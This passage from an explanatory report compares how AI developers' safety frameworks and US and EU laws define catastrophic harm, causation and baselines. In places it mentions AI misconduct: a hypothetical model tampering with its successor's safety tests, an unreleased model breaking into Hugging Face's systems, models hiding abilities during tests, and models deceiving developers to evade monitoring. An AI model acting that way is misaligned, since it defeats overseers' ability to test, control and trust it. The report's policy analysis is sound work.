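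The choice of judge adds further uncertainty. On Manifold, the person who wrote the question often decides how it resolves, so traders are betting partly on that person's idea of causation. A panel is less likely to be eccentric, but the 80% majority that Rosenberg and colleagues required makes a yes harder to reach when experts disagree. If it were disputed whether AI had caused a war, a panel might resolve the question as no even though most of its members agreed with a single judge who would have resolved it as yes.

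### The record so far

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

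Across all subjects, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither did better than a simple formula that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen. Combining forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and the combined forecasts may have been slightly better than the formula.

In the tournament described in the 2023 study, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how large they thought the long-term risks were, so the record so far gives no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction to the experts' 3%. The results therefore give little support to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, who argued that the case for AI risk was probably weak if it could not persuade people with good forecasting records.

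The resolved questions covered topics such as test scores, the price of hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines remove from the air. A judge could settle most of them by looking up a number. They therefore provide little evidence of how well people can predict disasters caused by AI, and none of whether a panel could agree that AI had caused one. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including some about casualties from nuclear weapons.

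## How AI companies define the harm their safety frameworks cover

An AI company has to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has been hurt. Many large developers therefore publish a safety framework, which describes the most serious harms they want to prevent, the abilities that would make a model dangerous, and the safeguards such a model needs. The definition of harm matters most when the company chooses which abilities to test for.

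AI companies usually judge their own risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough.

### From "directly causes" to "plain meaning"

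Anthropic's policy has gone through nine versions. The first, in September 2023, covered catastrophic risks in which a model "directly causes large scale devastation", such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The devastation also had to meet a but-for test, meaning that it would not have happened without the model. Anthropic counted terrorists using a model to build a biological weapon, so "directly" cannot have ruled out human action between the model and the deaths. It more likely excluded longer causal chains, such as one in which diplomacy deteriorates over twenty years.

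Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect in July 2026, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", without such a formula. The term covers the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic addresses the specific figures set by laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

A chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would have matched Anthropic's 2023 examples of catastrophic harm. It might not destabilise any global system, and careful readers could disagree about whether it is catastrophic in the ordinary sense. In practice, Anthropic's safeguards have always depended on thresholds for what a model can do, not on a number of deaths.

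The thresholds have changed more than the definition has. In October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own, because it decided that this ability, at the level it first had in mind, did not require stronger safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that speed up AI research. Anthropic added another in March 2025 for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). The February 2026 rewrite replaced most of this scheme, and Anthropic has revised the wording several times since.

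### Four thresholds and their causal tests

The current policy has four thresholds, and each requires a different link between the AI and the harm.

The first threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. This test is loose because significant help can include helping a group that would have succeeded anyway with another year of work.

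The second threshold, for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, is closer to a but-for test. The model must be able to replace a scarce expert. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world. The weapon must be capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse, which means millions of deaths. Anthropic suggests that the baseline for comparison be a world whose best AI models are those of 2023.

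An AI system can meet Anthropic's third threshold without causing a catastrophe. The threshold applies if people rely heavily on the system, it has access to sensitive assets, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially and irreversibly more likely. Suppose a model working inside an AI company tampers with the safety tests of its successor. The successor passes, goes on sale with a dangerous flaw, and contributes to a disaster five years later. It would be hard to call the first model a direct cause of the disaster, but it is what Ord calls a risk factor. Under the current policy, the sabotage matters as soon as it raises the odds of a disaster, even if none happens.

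Anthropic expects the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to arise mainly inside AI companies for now, and later perhaps in governments. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a chapter on this risk, which argues that such harm is more likely to come from use of the models within the company than from customers' use.

The fourth threshold concerns AI that can automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Anthropic names energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself, but tests only for AI research. A model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost would cross the threshold. A doubling of the pace of AI progress would also cross it, if automation is plausibly a substantial part of the reason and progress seems likely to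 keep accelerating.

Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one. If the effective scale of training normally grows ninefold in a year, it grows about 81-fold in a year at double the pace.

In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that, to cross this threshold, the pace of AI progress must be double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate achieved without such help. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the rate of progress, but AI tools made up the loss, so progress continued at last year's rate. A but-for test would count this as a doubling, because progress would have been half as fast without the tools. Anthropic decided that it would not cross the threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement and a steady trend suggests that progress will continue at a similar pace.

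The word "expect" has already affected what Anthropic reports about the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's stock-market filing of 10 November, in which Anthropic reported that it had met the threshold based on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety documentation covers a single model while the filing is about where the company's research is going.

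METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) places the crossing earlier, finding it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The two findings are consistent because the threshold is an early warning, which a company can cross long before anyone is in danger.

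### OpenAI and "net new" harm

OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It uses five criteria to decide which abilities to track. There must be a plausible causal path from the ability to severe harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

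Harm is net new if nobody could cause it with existing tools ("e.g., available as of 2021") and without frontier AI. This applies a but-for test to a type of harm instead of a single event. The criterion also covers familiar harm at a new scale, from a new kind of attacker or at a lower cost. An outbreak started by a state laboratory would not be net new, because states have been able to make biological weapons for decades. The same outbreak started by two students would be net new if students could not have caused it in 2021.

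Three areas pass all five criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has a "High" level for models that significantly increase an existing danger and a "Critical" level for models that create an unprecedented one. For biology, High means that the model gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would provide. Critical means, among other things, that an expert could use the model to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

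OpenAI measures self-improvement against a later baseline, 2024. A model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. One sign of the Critical level is that a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. This fivefold speedup is a far more demanding test than Anthropic's doubling. If automation tripled the pace of AI progress, with every sign of speeding up further, Anthropic would count its threshold as crossed, but the pace would still be too slow to meet OpenAI's measure for Critical.

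OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. In August 2026 it found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached that level for cyberattacks, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still under way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, still uses the same three areas. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both new models were rated Critical for cyberattacks and High for biology and chemistry.

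The revision also concerns when harm can happen. Under the 2025 framework, most safeguards for a High model had to be ready before release, and only Critical models needed them throughout development. Then an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that building and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models improve, and that it needed a broader approach than the current framework.

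Like Anthropic, OpenAI has a second definition for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that a separate document would show how its practices match the requirements of California and the European Union, while the *Preparedness Framework* would remain the foundation. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm from developing, storing, using or deploying OpenAI's most advanced models. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives the threshold as more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An attack that killed 60 people would therefore count under the *Frontier Governance Framework* but fall far below the threshold in the *Preparedness Framework*.

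### Three other developers

OpenAI credits Meta's Frontier AI Framework with informing its five criteria. The February 2025 version of Meta's framework covered large-scale, devastating and possibly irreversible harm to humanity, and it also required the harm to be net new. Meta reserved its most severe rating for a model that "uniquely enables" an attack capable of such harm, and would stop developing that model. If a model gave attackers significant help, but not enough to carry out the attack, Meta would keep it inside the company.

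The word "uniquely" makes this the strictest causal test of any framework discussed here, and it raises the problem of the two fires. If two companies' models could each guide a novice through making the same virus, then on a literal reading neither model uniquely enables the attack, even though the novice would need at least one of them.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a looser test. A model reaches the threshold for weapons or cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to add to the expected harm "at severe scale". Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so a model could reach the threshold by slightly raising the probability of a rare disaster. The framework also covers models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, models that speed up AI research, and models that might work against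 human control.

Amazon's framework, also from February 2025, covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. For weapons and cyberattacks, Amazon considered whether a model gives "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools.

| Framework | Minimum harm | Causal test | Baseline | Routes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2026) | Existential threats or destabilised global systems, with no general figure | Significant help, replacing a scarce expert, raising the odds of a later catastrophe, or doubling the pace of research | AI models of 2023 for new weapons; pace of progress without significant AI help for research | Misuse and autonomous action |
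| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Harm is net new | Tools of 2021; pace of research in 2024 | Misuse and autonomous action |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe scale", with no figure | Model adds to expected harm | Harm expected without the model; historical pace of progress for research | Misuse, including manipulation, and autonomous action |
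| Meta (2025) | Devastating harm to humanity, with no figure | Model uniquely enables the harm | Existing tools and resources | Misuse |
| Amazon (2025) | Severe risk to public safety, with no figure | Material uplift | Other publicly available research and tools | Misuse and automated AI research |

All five frameworks cover misuse for weapons or cyberattacks, but not always both. Anthropic's current policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. Its closest provision is a recommendation, attached to the threshold for automated research, that no user should become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI tracks the ability to carry out cyberattacks, and its description of the Critical level mentions hacking military systems. A group that broke into an early-warning network to fake an attack, as in the 2040 war, would be using that ability.

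### Fixed and moving baselines

OpenAI's baseline (2021) and Anthropic's (2023) are fixed, while "existing tools" and "publicly available" are baselines that shift with what exists and what is public at the time. The difference matters little in the short run, but over several years it can determine whether a danger counts at all.

Suppose a group trying to make a biological weapon with 2021 tools has a 2% chance of success. Six companies then release models one after another, each raising the chance by two percentage points over the best model already on sale. Every company has promised strong safeguards for any model that raises the chance by five points or more.

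| Release | Chance of success | Increase over the previous model | Increase over 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4% | 2 points | 2 points |
| Second | 6% | 2 points | 4 points |
| Third | 8% | 2 points | 6 points |
| Fourth | 10% | 2 points | 8 points |
| Fifth | 12% | 2 points | 10 points |
| Sixth | 14% | 2 points | 12 points |

With the moving baseline, no company reaches the five-point limit, so all six keep their promises even though the attackers' chance of success rises sevenfold. With the fixed baseline, every model from the third onwards needs strong safeguards.

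A moving baseline also makes an ability stop counting once it becomes common. If a seventh company releases a model as good as the sixth, its increase over the best existing model is zero. A company with a fixed baseline would still record 12 points, even in 2035 if every phone had the same ability by then.

That persistence is the main complaint about fixed baselines. If the seventh company withdrew its model, attackers would use the sixth company's and their chance would stay at 14%. Meanwhile, a safeguard that blocks questions about dangerous viruses will sometimes block a vaccine researcher too. A comparison with 2021 also becomes harder to test, because people in a control group would need the internet as it was that year, before search engines began to answer questions with AI.

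A fixed baseline measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger since a given year, which is what a government would want to know. A moving baseline measures how much danger a single release adds today, given everything else on sale.

OpenAI decides whether a model is dangerous by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. When its safety group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. Anthropic similarly uses a 2023 baseline in one threshold and allows itself to consider rivals' models when it decides whether to go ahead.

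### The marginal-risk argument

A company that uses a moving baseline can argue that it should sell a dangerous model because the model adds little to the danger that others have already created. Marginal risk is this added danger, while absolute risk is the total danger from the model, regardless of what else is on sale.

If a rival sells an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers will use that model, and strict controls on the safer product will mostly inconvenience honest customers. Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

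But every developer can make the same argument. If six companies had equally capable models, each could accurately say that its marginal risk was close to zero, even if withdrawing all six models would prevent many catastrophes. Each release lowers the marginal risk of the next, so the argument becomes easier to make as more companies act on it. Only the first company to offer a dangerous ability can't make this argument, but it may point to a rival it expects to catch up within months.

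OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The last condition would stop two companies with the same rule from lowering their safeguards below each other's. It does less if a third company with no such rule releases a powerful model with almost no safeguards, because the other two could then lower theirs until they were only slightly better. The condition about overall risk might not prevent this, because each company could correctly judge that its own change made little difference to that risk. The requirement to announce the change is probably more useful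 than it looks, since it gives governments and customers a chance to object.

Anthropic used to focus on the absolute risk from its models, and considered how much they added to existing risk only as an exception. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". But under a footnote, if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the danger.

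The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. For weapons that a novice might make, for instance, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard, but it will not promise to follow all of the recommendations alone. Its stated reason was the risk that a careful company would pause while careless ones did not. It wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

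Anthropic has kept part of its old promise, with conditions. If it has a model past the threshold for automated research, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment requires a delay in what seems the most likely case, where several companies are close together and only some of them are careful. Anthropic says that it remains free to pause in that case and would strongly consider it.

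Anthropic has also made it harder to use the marginal-risk argument without disclosing it. Its risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months, must acknowledge significant absolute risk even where the marginal contribution is small. When the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need explicit approval for the report from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic must also publish how its models compare with its rivals' and what it has done to press for regulation. These rules don't prevent a release, but they let outsiders see how much the case for it depends on other companies' models.

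### Harms outside the frameworks

Each framework starts from a dangerous ability, so it tends to miss harm that requires no special ability. In the 2040 war, the cabinet decides to fight because a summary of satellite pictures was wrong. A weak model could have made that mistake, probably more easily than a strong one. The missile system that fires without orders may also be quite simple. Both are dangerous because of the authority people gave them, and testing a model before release shows little about where customers will install it. Anthropic's threshold for sabotage comes closest to covering such harm, since it depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access, but it concerns systems capable of subterfuge, not ones that merely make mistakes.

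None of the five frameworks covers a war that people fight over AI. Anthropic's threshold for automated research does mention disruption of the balance of power, which is what the government that bombs its rival's data centres fears. But the safeguards for that threshold are meant to prevent theft of the model, misuse by outsiders or employees, and harmful action by the AI itself. Even if they all worked perfectly, that government could still grow more alarmed.

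The slow decay of diplomacy fails OpenAI's measurability criterion, because no test of a single model would reveal it. Being slow does not rule it out, because the last criterion covers harm that is either sudden or impossible to repair, and a permanent loss of human control would qualify. Kulveit and colleagues' milder scenario, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, would also fail the severity criterion, since it need not kill anyone or reduce anyone's wealth.

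In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its safety framework covers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change under a headline about mass manipulation and disinformation no longer being a critical risk. OpenAI explained the change more narrowly, writing that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would continue to forbid political manipulation under its other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added manipulation to its framework five months later.

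OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its tracked list in the same revision, for a more practical reason. The expertise needed to build one is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk. It moved the subject to a second list of areas that need more research, which also includes models that hide their abilities during tests or undermine their own safeguards. An extremely severe danger can therefore be left off the main list because the company can't measure it.

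The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects to this approach because the framework covers only specific, named and measurable dangers, which leaves out any disaster that nobody has thought of. OpenAI could answer that a safeguard needs a trigger, and that a company can hardly hold back a model because of a danger it can neither name nor test. Its second list partly meets the objection, but only for dangers that someone has already named.

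Anthropic limits its policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and handles other concerns through its rules for users and its research on how AI affects society. That research can influence what the company does, but its findings don't trigger any of the policy's thresholds. Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because they are beyond what a developer can address. That is a fair description of what one company can do, but it leaves governments to deal with faulty advice, wars over AI and the slow loss of human influence.

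## How laws define the harm

SB 53, a California law from September 2025, applies to companies that train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law is part of the reason Anthropic and OpenAI keep compliance documents alongside their safety frameworks. Its definition of catastrophic risk determines what companies must assess, disclose and report, but the law does not ban dangerous models or settle who pays after a disaster.

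### What SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in an online archive, gives a definition with several parts, and a risk must meet all of them. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage to property. The company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must "materially contribute" to that harm. Finally, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

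- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Material contribution is a looser test than but-for causation. If terrorists made a virus with two companies' models, and either model alone would have been enough, both companies contributed, even though neither was a but-for cause. The word "storage" means a company can also contribute by letting someone steal its model.

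The list of acts is much stricter. Help with weapons is the only item that covers misuse regardless of how closely people supervise the model. The item on cyberattacks and crimes covers autonomous action and misuse in which a person gives the model a goal and leaves it to work alone. The item on evading control covers autonomous action. The table applies the definition to the 2040 war, assuming the AI is always a model large enough for the law to cover.

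| Version of the war | Within the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile system fires without orders | Probably | It evades its user's control or kills without oversight |
| Small group fakes an incoming attack | Only if the model hacked the network without meaningful oversight | Helping a human hacker is not on the list |
| Cabinet acts on a faulty AI summary | No | A wrong summary is not on the list |
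| Government bombs its rival's data centres | No | The model does nothing |
| Diplomacy decays over twenty years | No | There is no single incident and no listed act |

SB 53's list excludes the cabinet's war, even though the AI summary materially contributed to thirty million deaths, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. Of the 1,000 imagined futures, the law could cover at most 25, or 2.5%: the 10 in which AI acts on its own and the 15 cases of misuse. The share would be lower if people closely directed the AI in some of the cyberattacks.

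### What the exclusions remove

SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). If a chatbot repeats a page from a chemistry textbook, the company does not have to count the resulting risk.

This exclusion sets the baseline for judging what a model adds. A company can compare its model's answers with a library or a search engine, but not with a rival's chatbot, so companies selling equally capable models can't cite one another's to argue that their own adds nothing. The baseline may still move. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions on a website, a company could argue that the website is now a source other than a foundation model.

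Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. If the US military lawfully used a frontier model to choose targets, the resulting deaths would fall outside the definition. The missile system that fires without orders is harder to classify, because installing it may have been lawful even if nobody authorised the launch. SB 53 does not specify whether the exclusion depends on the installation or the launch. The exclusion does not mention foreign governments.

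SB 53 also excludes harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose a factory uses a frontier model to write its safety notices and an older program to control its valves, and the older program releases a toxic gas. The frontier model did not help cause the leak. The general definition would probably exclude this case anyway, but the separate clause makes it clear that a model's involvement is not enough.

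A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. This settles the problem that DeepSeek raised for forecasting questions.

The phrase "single incident" is easier to overlook than the exclusions, but it may rule out more cases. If an unsupervised AI system steals $30 million from each of 40 hospitals over a year, the total loss is $1.2 billion, but each theft counted separately falls far below the threshold. The same loss from one break-in at a company that handles all 40 hospitals' payments would exceed it. A court might treat the 40 thefts as one incident if the same instruction set them off, but SB 53 does not define "single incident".

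### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 separately defines the "critical safety incidents" that companies report. These include any harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. They also include loss of control of a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it works), if even one person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.

The remaining type of incident doesn't require any injury, and it is the only kind of near miss that companies have to report. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

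A company must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents.

From 1 January 2027, the Office must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must not name the companies or include information that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It may be all that outsiders see, because the reports themselves are exempt from California's public records law.

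SB 53's whistleblower protections use slightly broader definitions. They cover a frontier developer's smaller foundation models as well as its largest ones, and they count the theft of model weights as a critical incident even if it leads only to property damage.

### How the wording changed

State senator Scott Wiener had tried a tougher approach in SB 1047, which reached the governor in 2024. It would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Under the final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), a harm counted only if the model had "caused or materially enabled" it. Critical harms included mass casualties from weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with limited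 human oversight, as well as other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

That last item could have covered disasters nobody had thought of, and perhaps even the cabinet's war. SB 1047 also counted a "series of cyberattacks". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes an earlier draft that more explicitly added up damage over "multiple related incidents".

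Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, which the same committee quotes in its September analysis of *SB 53* (2025), he objected mainly to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models. He also said it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting. SB 53 ignores these factors too, which is one reason it doesn't cover the case of the cabinet's faulty summary.

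Wiener's next bill, SB 53, started out broader than the law it became. In July 2025, according to the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), the definition covered harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". A model only had to be able to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, and crimes counted if the model committed them with "limited" human intervention. The 40 hospital thefts could have qualified as one scheme, and a cyberattack that people directed from start to finish could also have met the definition.

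The California Chamber of Commerce and allied industry groups objected to many of these words. They told the committee that ordinary software could already assist in a cyberattack, and that it was contradictory to list both a single incident and a course of conduct. They also wanted companies' safety plans to exclude publicly available data, immaterial contributions, blackmail, theft by deception, cyber threats and "federation operation", presumably meaning federal operations.

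In an August letter, *Senate Bill 53* (2025), the Business Software Alliance also criticised the phrase "assist in". The trade group, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that "materially contribute" was too broad and might be impossible to determine. The draft bill treated any unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical incident, and the letter pointed out that this included a clerical error that briefly gave an employee access but changed nothing.

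By September, the definition no longer included the terms "assist in", "scheme" and "course of conduct". "Limited" human intervention had become "no meaningful" oversight, and access to weights counted only if someone was hurt. The new exclusions covered public information and lawful federal activity. The committee's analysis attributes the narrowing to opponents' concerns in general and does not link each change to a specific letter.

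The industry groups did not get everything they wanted. The definition still included "materially contribute", extortion and theft by false pretences. The committee's July amendments also made the threshold easier to meet, lowering it from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

| Text | Minimum harm | Causal link | AI's part in a cyberattack | More than one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
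| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Mass casualties, or $500 million for cyberattacks and crimes | Caused or materially enabled | Conducts it or gives precise instructions | Yes, for cyberattacks |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | More than 100 people or $1 billion | Materially contributes | Conducts or assists | Yes, if part of one scheme or course of conduct |
| SB 53, enacted | More than 50 people or $1 billion | Materially contributes | Acts without meaningful oversight | No |

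### New York and the intervening human

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it used the term "critical harm" and the phrase "caused or materially enabled". The harm had to involve at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, and result from either a weapon of mass destruction or conduct by an AI model that would be a crime if a person did it. An earlier draft on the New York State Senate's website covered such conduct if the model acted with "limited human intervention", but the version that passed required "no meaningful human intervention". California made the same change three months later.

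The RAISE Act also limited when harm by an "intervening human actor" counted as the result of an AI company's activities. The activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of them, and the company had to have been reasonably able to prevent or reduce the harm, for instance through a different design or better security.

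This clause is a compromise between two approaches to proximate cause. If terrorists used a model to make a virus, Hart and Honoré's rule would usually relieve the company of responsibility, while a pure foreseeability test would not. New York's clause used foreseeability but also depended on whether the company could have done anything about the harm. A company with excellent safeguards might therefore fall outside the definition even if its model was necessary for the attack.

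Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the RAISE Act to be closer to California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. She then negotiated a compromise with the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* confirms that the two states now define catastrophic risk in the same way. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

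The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, drops the clause about intervening people. A provision in the part on penalties preserves a company's right to argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for harm. This protects companies much less than the old clause, under which a terrorist's decision could exclude an attack from the definition. A company can now blame the terrorist, but it still has to assess the risk and report the incident.

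New York kept a shorter deadline than California's 15 days. A company must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. The Business Software Alliance had complained that California's law left unclear whether the deadline ran from a company's first suspicion or only from confirmation. New York's law settles that question but gives companies less time. The state's first annual summary is due in January 2028.

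### Indirect harm in Europe

The European Union's AI Act uses a much broader causal test for reporting. It defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to at least one death; serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, must report these incidents to national authorities, and companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models must report theirs to the EU's AI Office.

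The European Commission explained "indirectly" in draft guidance in September 2025. One of its examples is an AI system that misreads a medical scan, leading a doctor to choose the wrong treatment and harm the patient. The AI system counts as an indirect cause of the harm even though the doctor chose the treatment. The faulty satellite summary misleads ministers in the same way, but the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Harm caused by such a system would therefore not count as a serious incident under the Act, even if the system misled a whole cabinet.

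The Act's other main term, "systemic risk", covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. To qualify, a risk must have a large effect on the EU market, through the models' reach or through harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and must be able to spread at scale. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, and the harm need not come from a single incident, so the slow loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could qualify.

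The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 as a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, gives companies a shorter list to work from in practice. Those that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, but have more discretion over what they find. Apart from manipulation, the four resemble California's list, although the Code covers attacks that people direct as well as those that AI carries out alone.

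### Paying for the harm

Reporting laws can use a loose causal test because a report, unlike a lawsuit, doesn't have to settle who is to blame. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue AI developers under product liability rules. Plaintiffs would have to show, for example, that an unsafe design or a failure to give adequate warnings caused their injury.

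Suppose a gang uses a company's AI model to attack a hospital and a patient dies. The family would argue that the attack was foreseeable and that better safeguards would have stopped it. The company would reply that the gang chose to attack, and perhaps that another company's model would have helped it just as well. These are questions of proximate cause and but-for causation, and the company could win on either of them even if the law required it to report the attack.

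### One attack under several laws

The reporting rules can treat the same deaths differently, as a hypothetical attack shows. In 2030, a criminal gang uses a Californian company's frontier model to disable ambulance dispatch software in Los Angeles, New York and Milan. The ambulances arrive late, and 120 people die in one night. Gang members choose the target, read the model's code and approve every step.

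This attack killed far more than 50 people in a single incident and the model materially contributed, but California would not require the company to report it because the gang supervised the model throughout. The company would not have to report it under New York's amended law either. The RAISE Act as passed in 2025 would not have counted the deaths as a critical harm, because the model acted with meaningful human intervention. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required the company to report the attack within 72 hours, because the bill covered models that give precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure.

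The company would probably have to report the attack to the EU's AI Office, since its model led indirectly to deaths in Milan. The Code of Practice allows up to 10 days for an initial report when someone has died.

The attack would instead count in both American states if the gang told the model to extort money from the ambulance company and then let the model work without further direction.

| Version of the attack | California | New York | European Union |
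|---|---|---|---|
| Gang approves every step | No report | No report | Probably within 10 days |
| Model works unsupervised | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Probably within 10 days |
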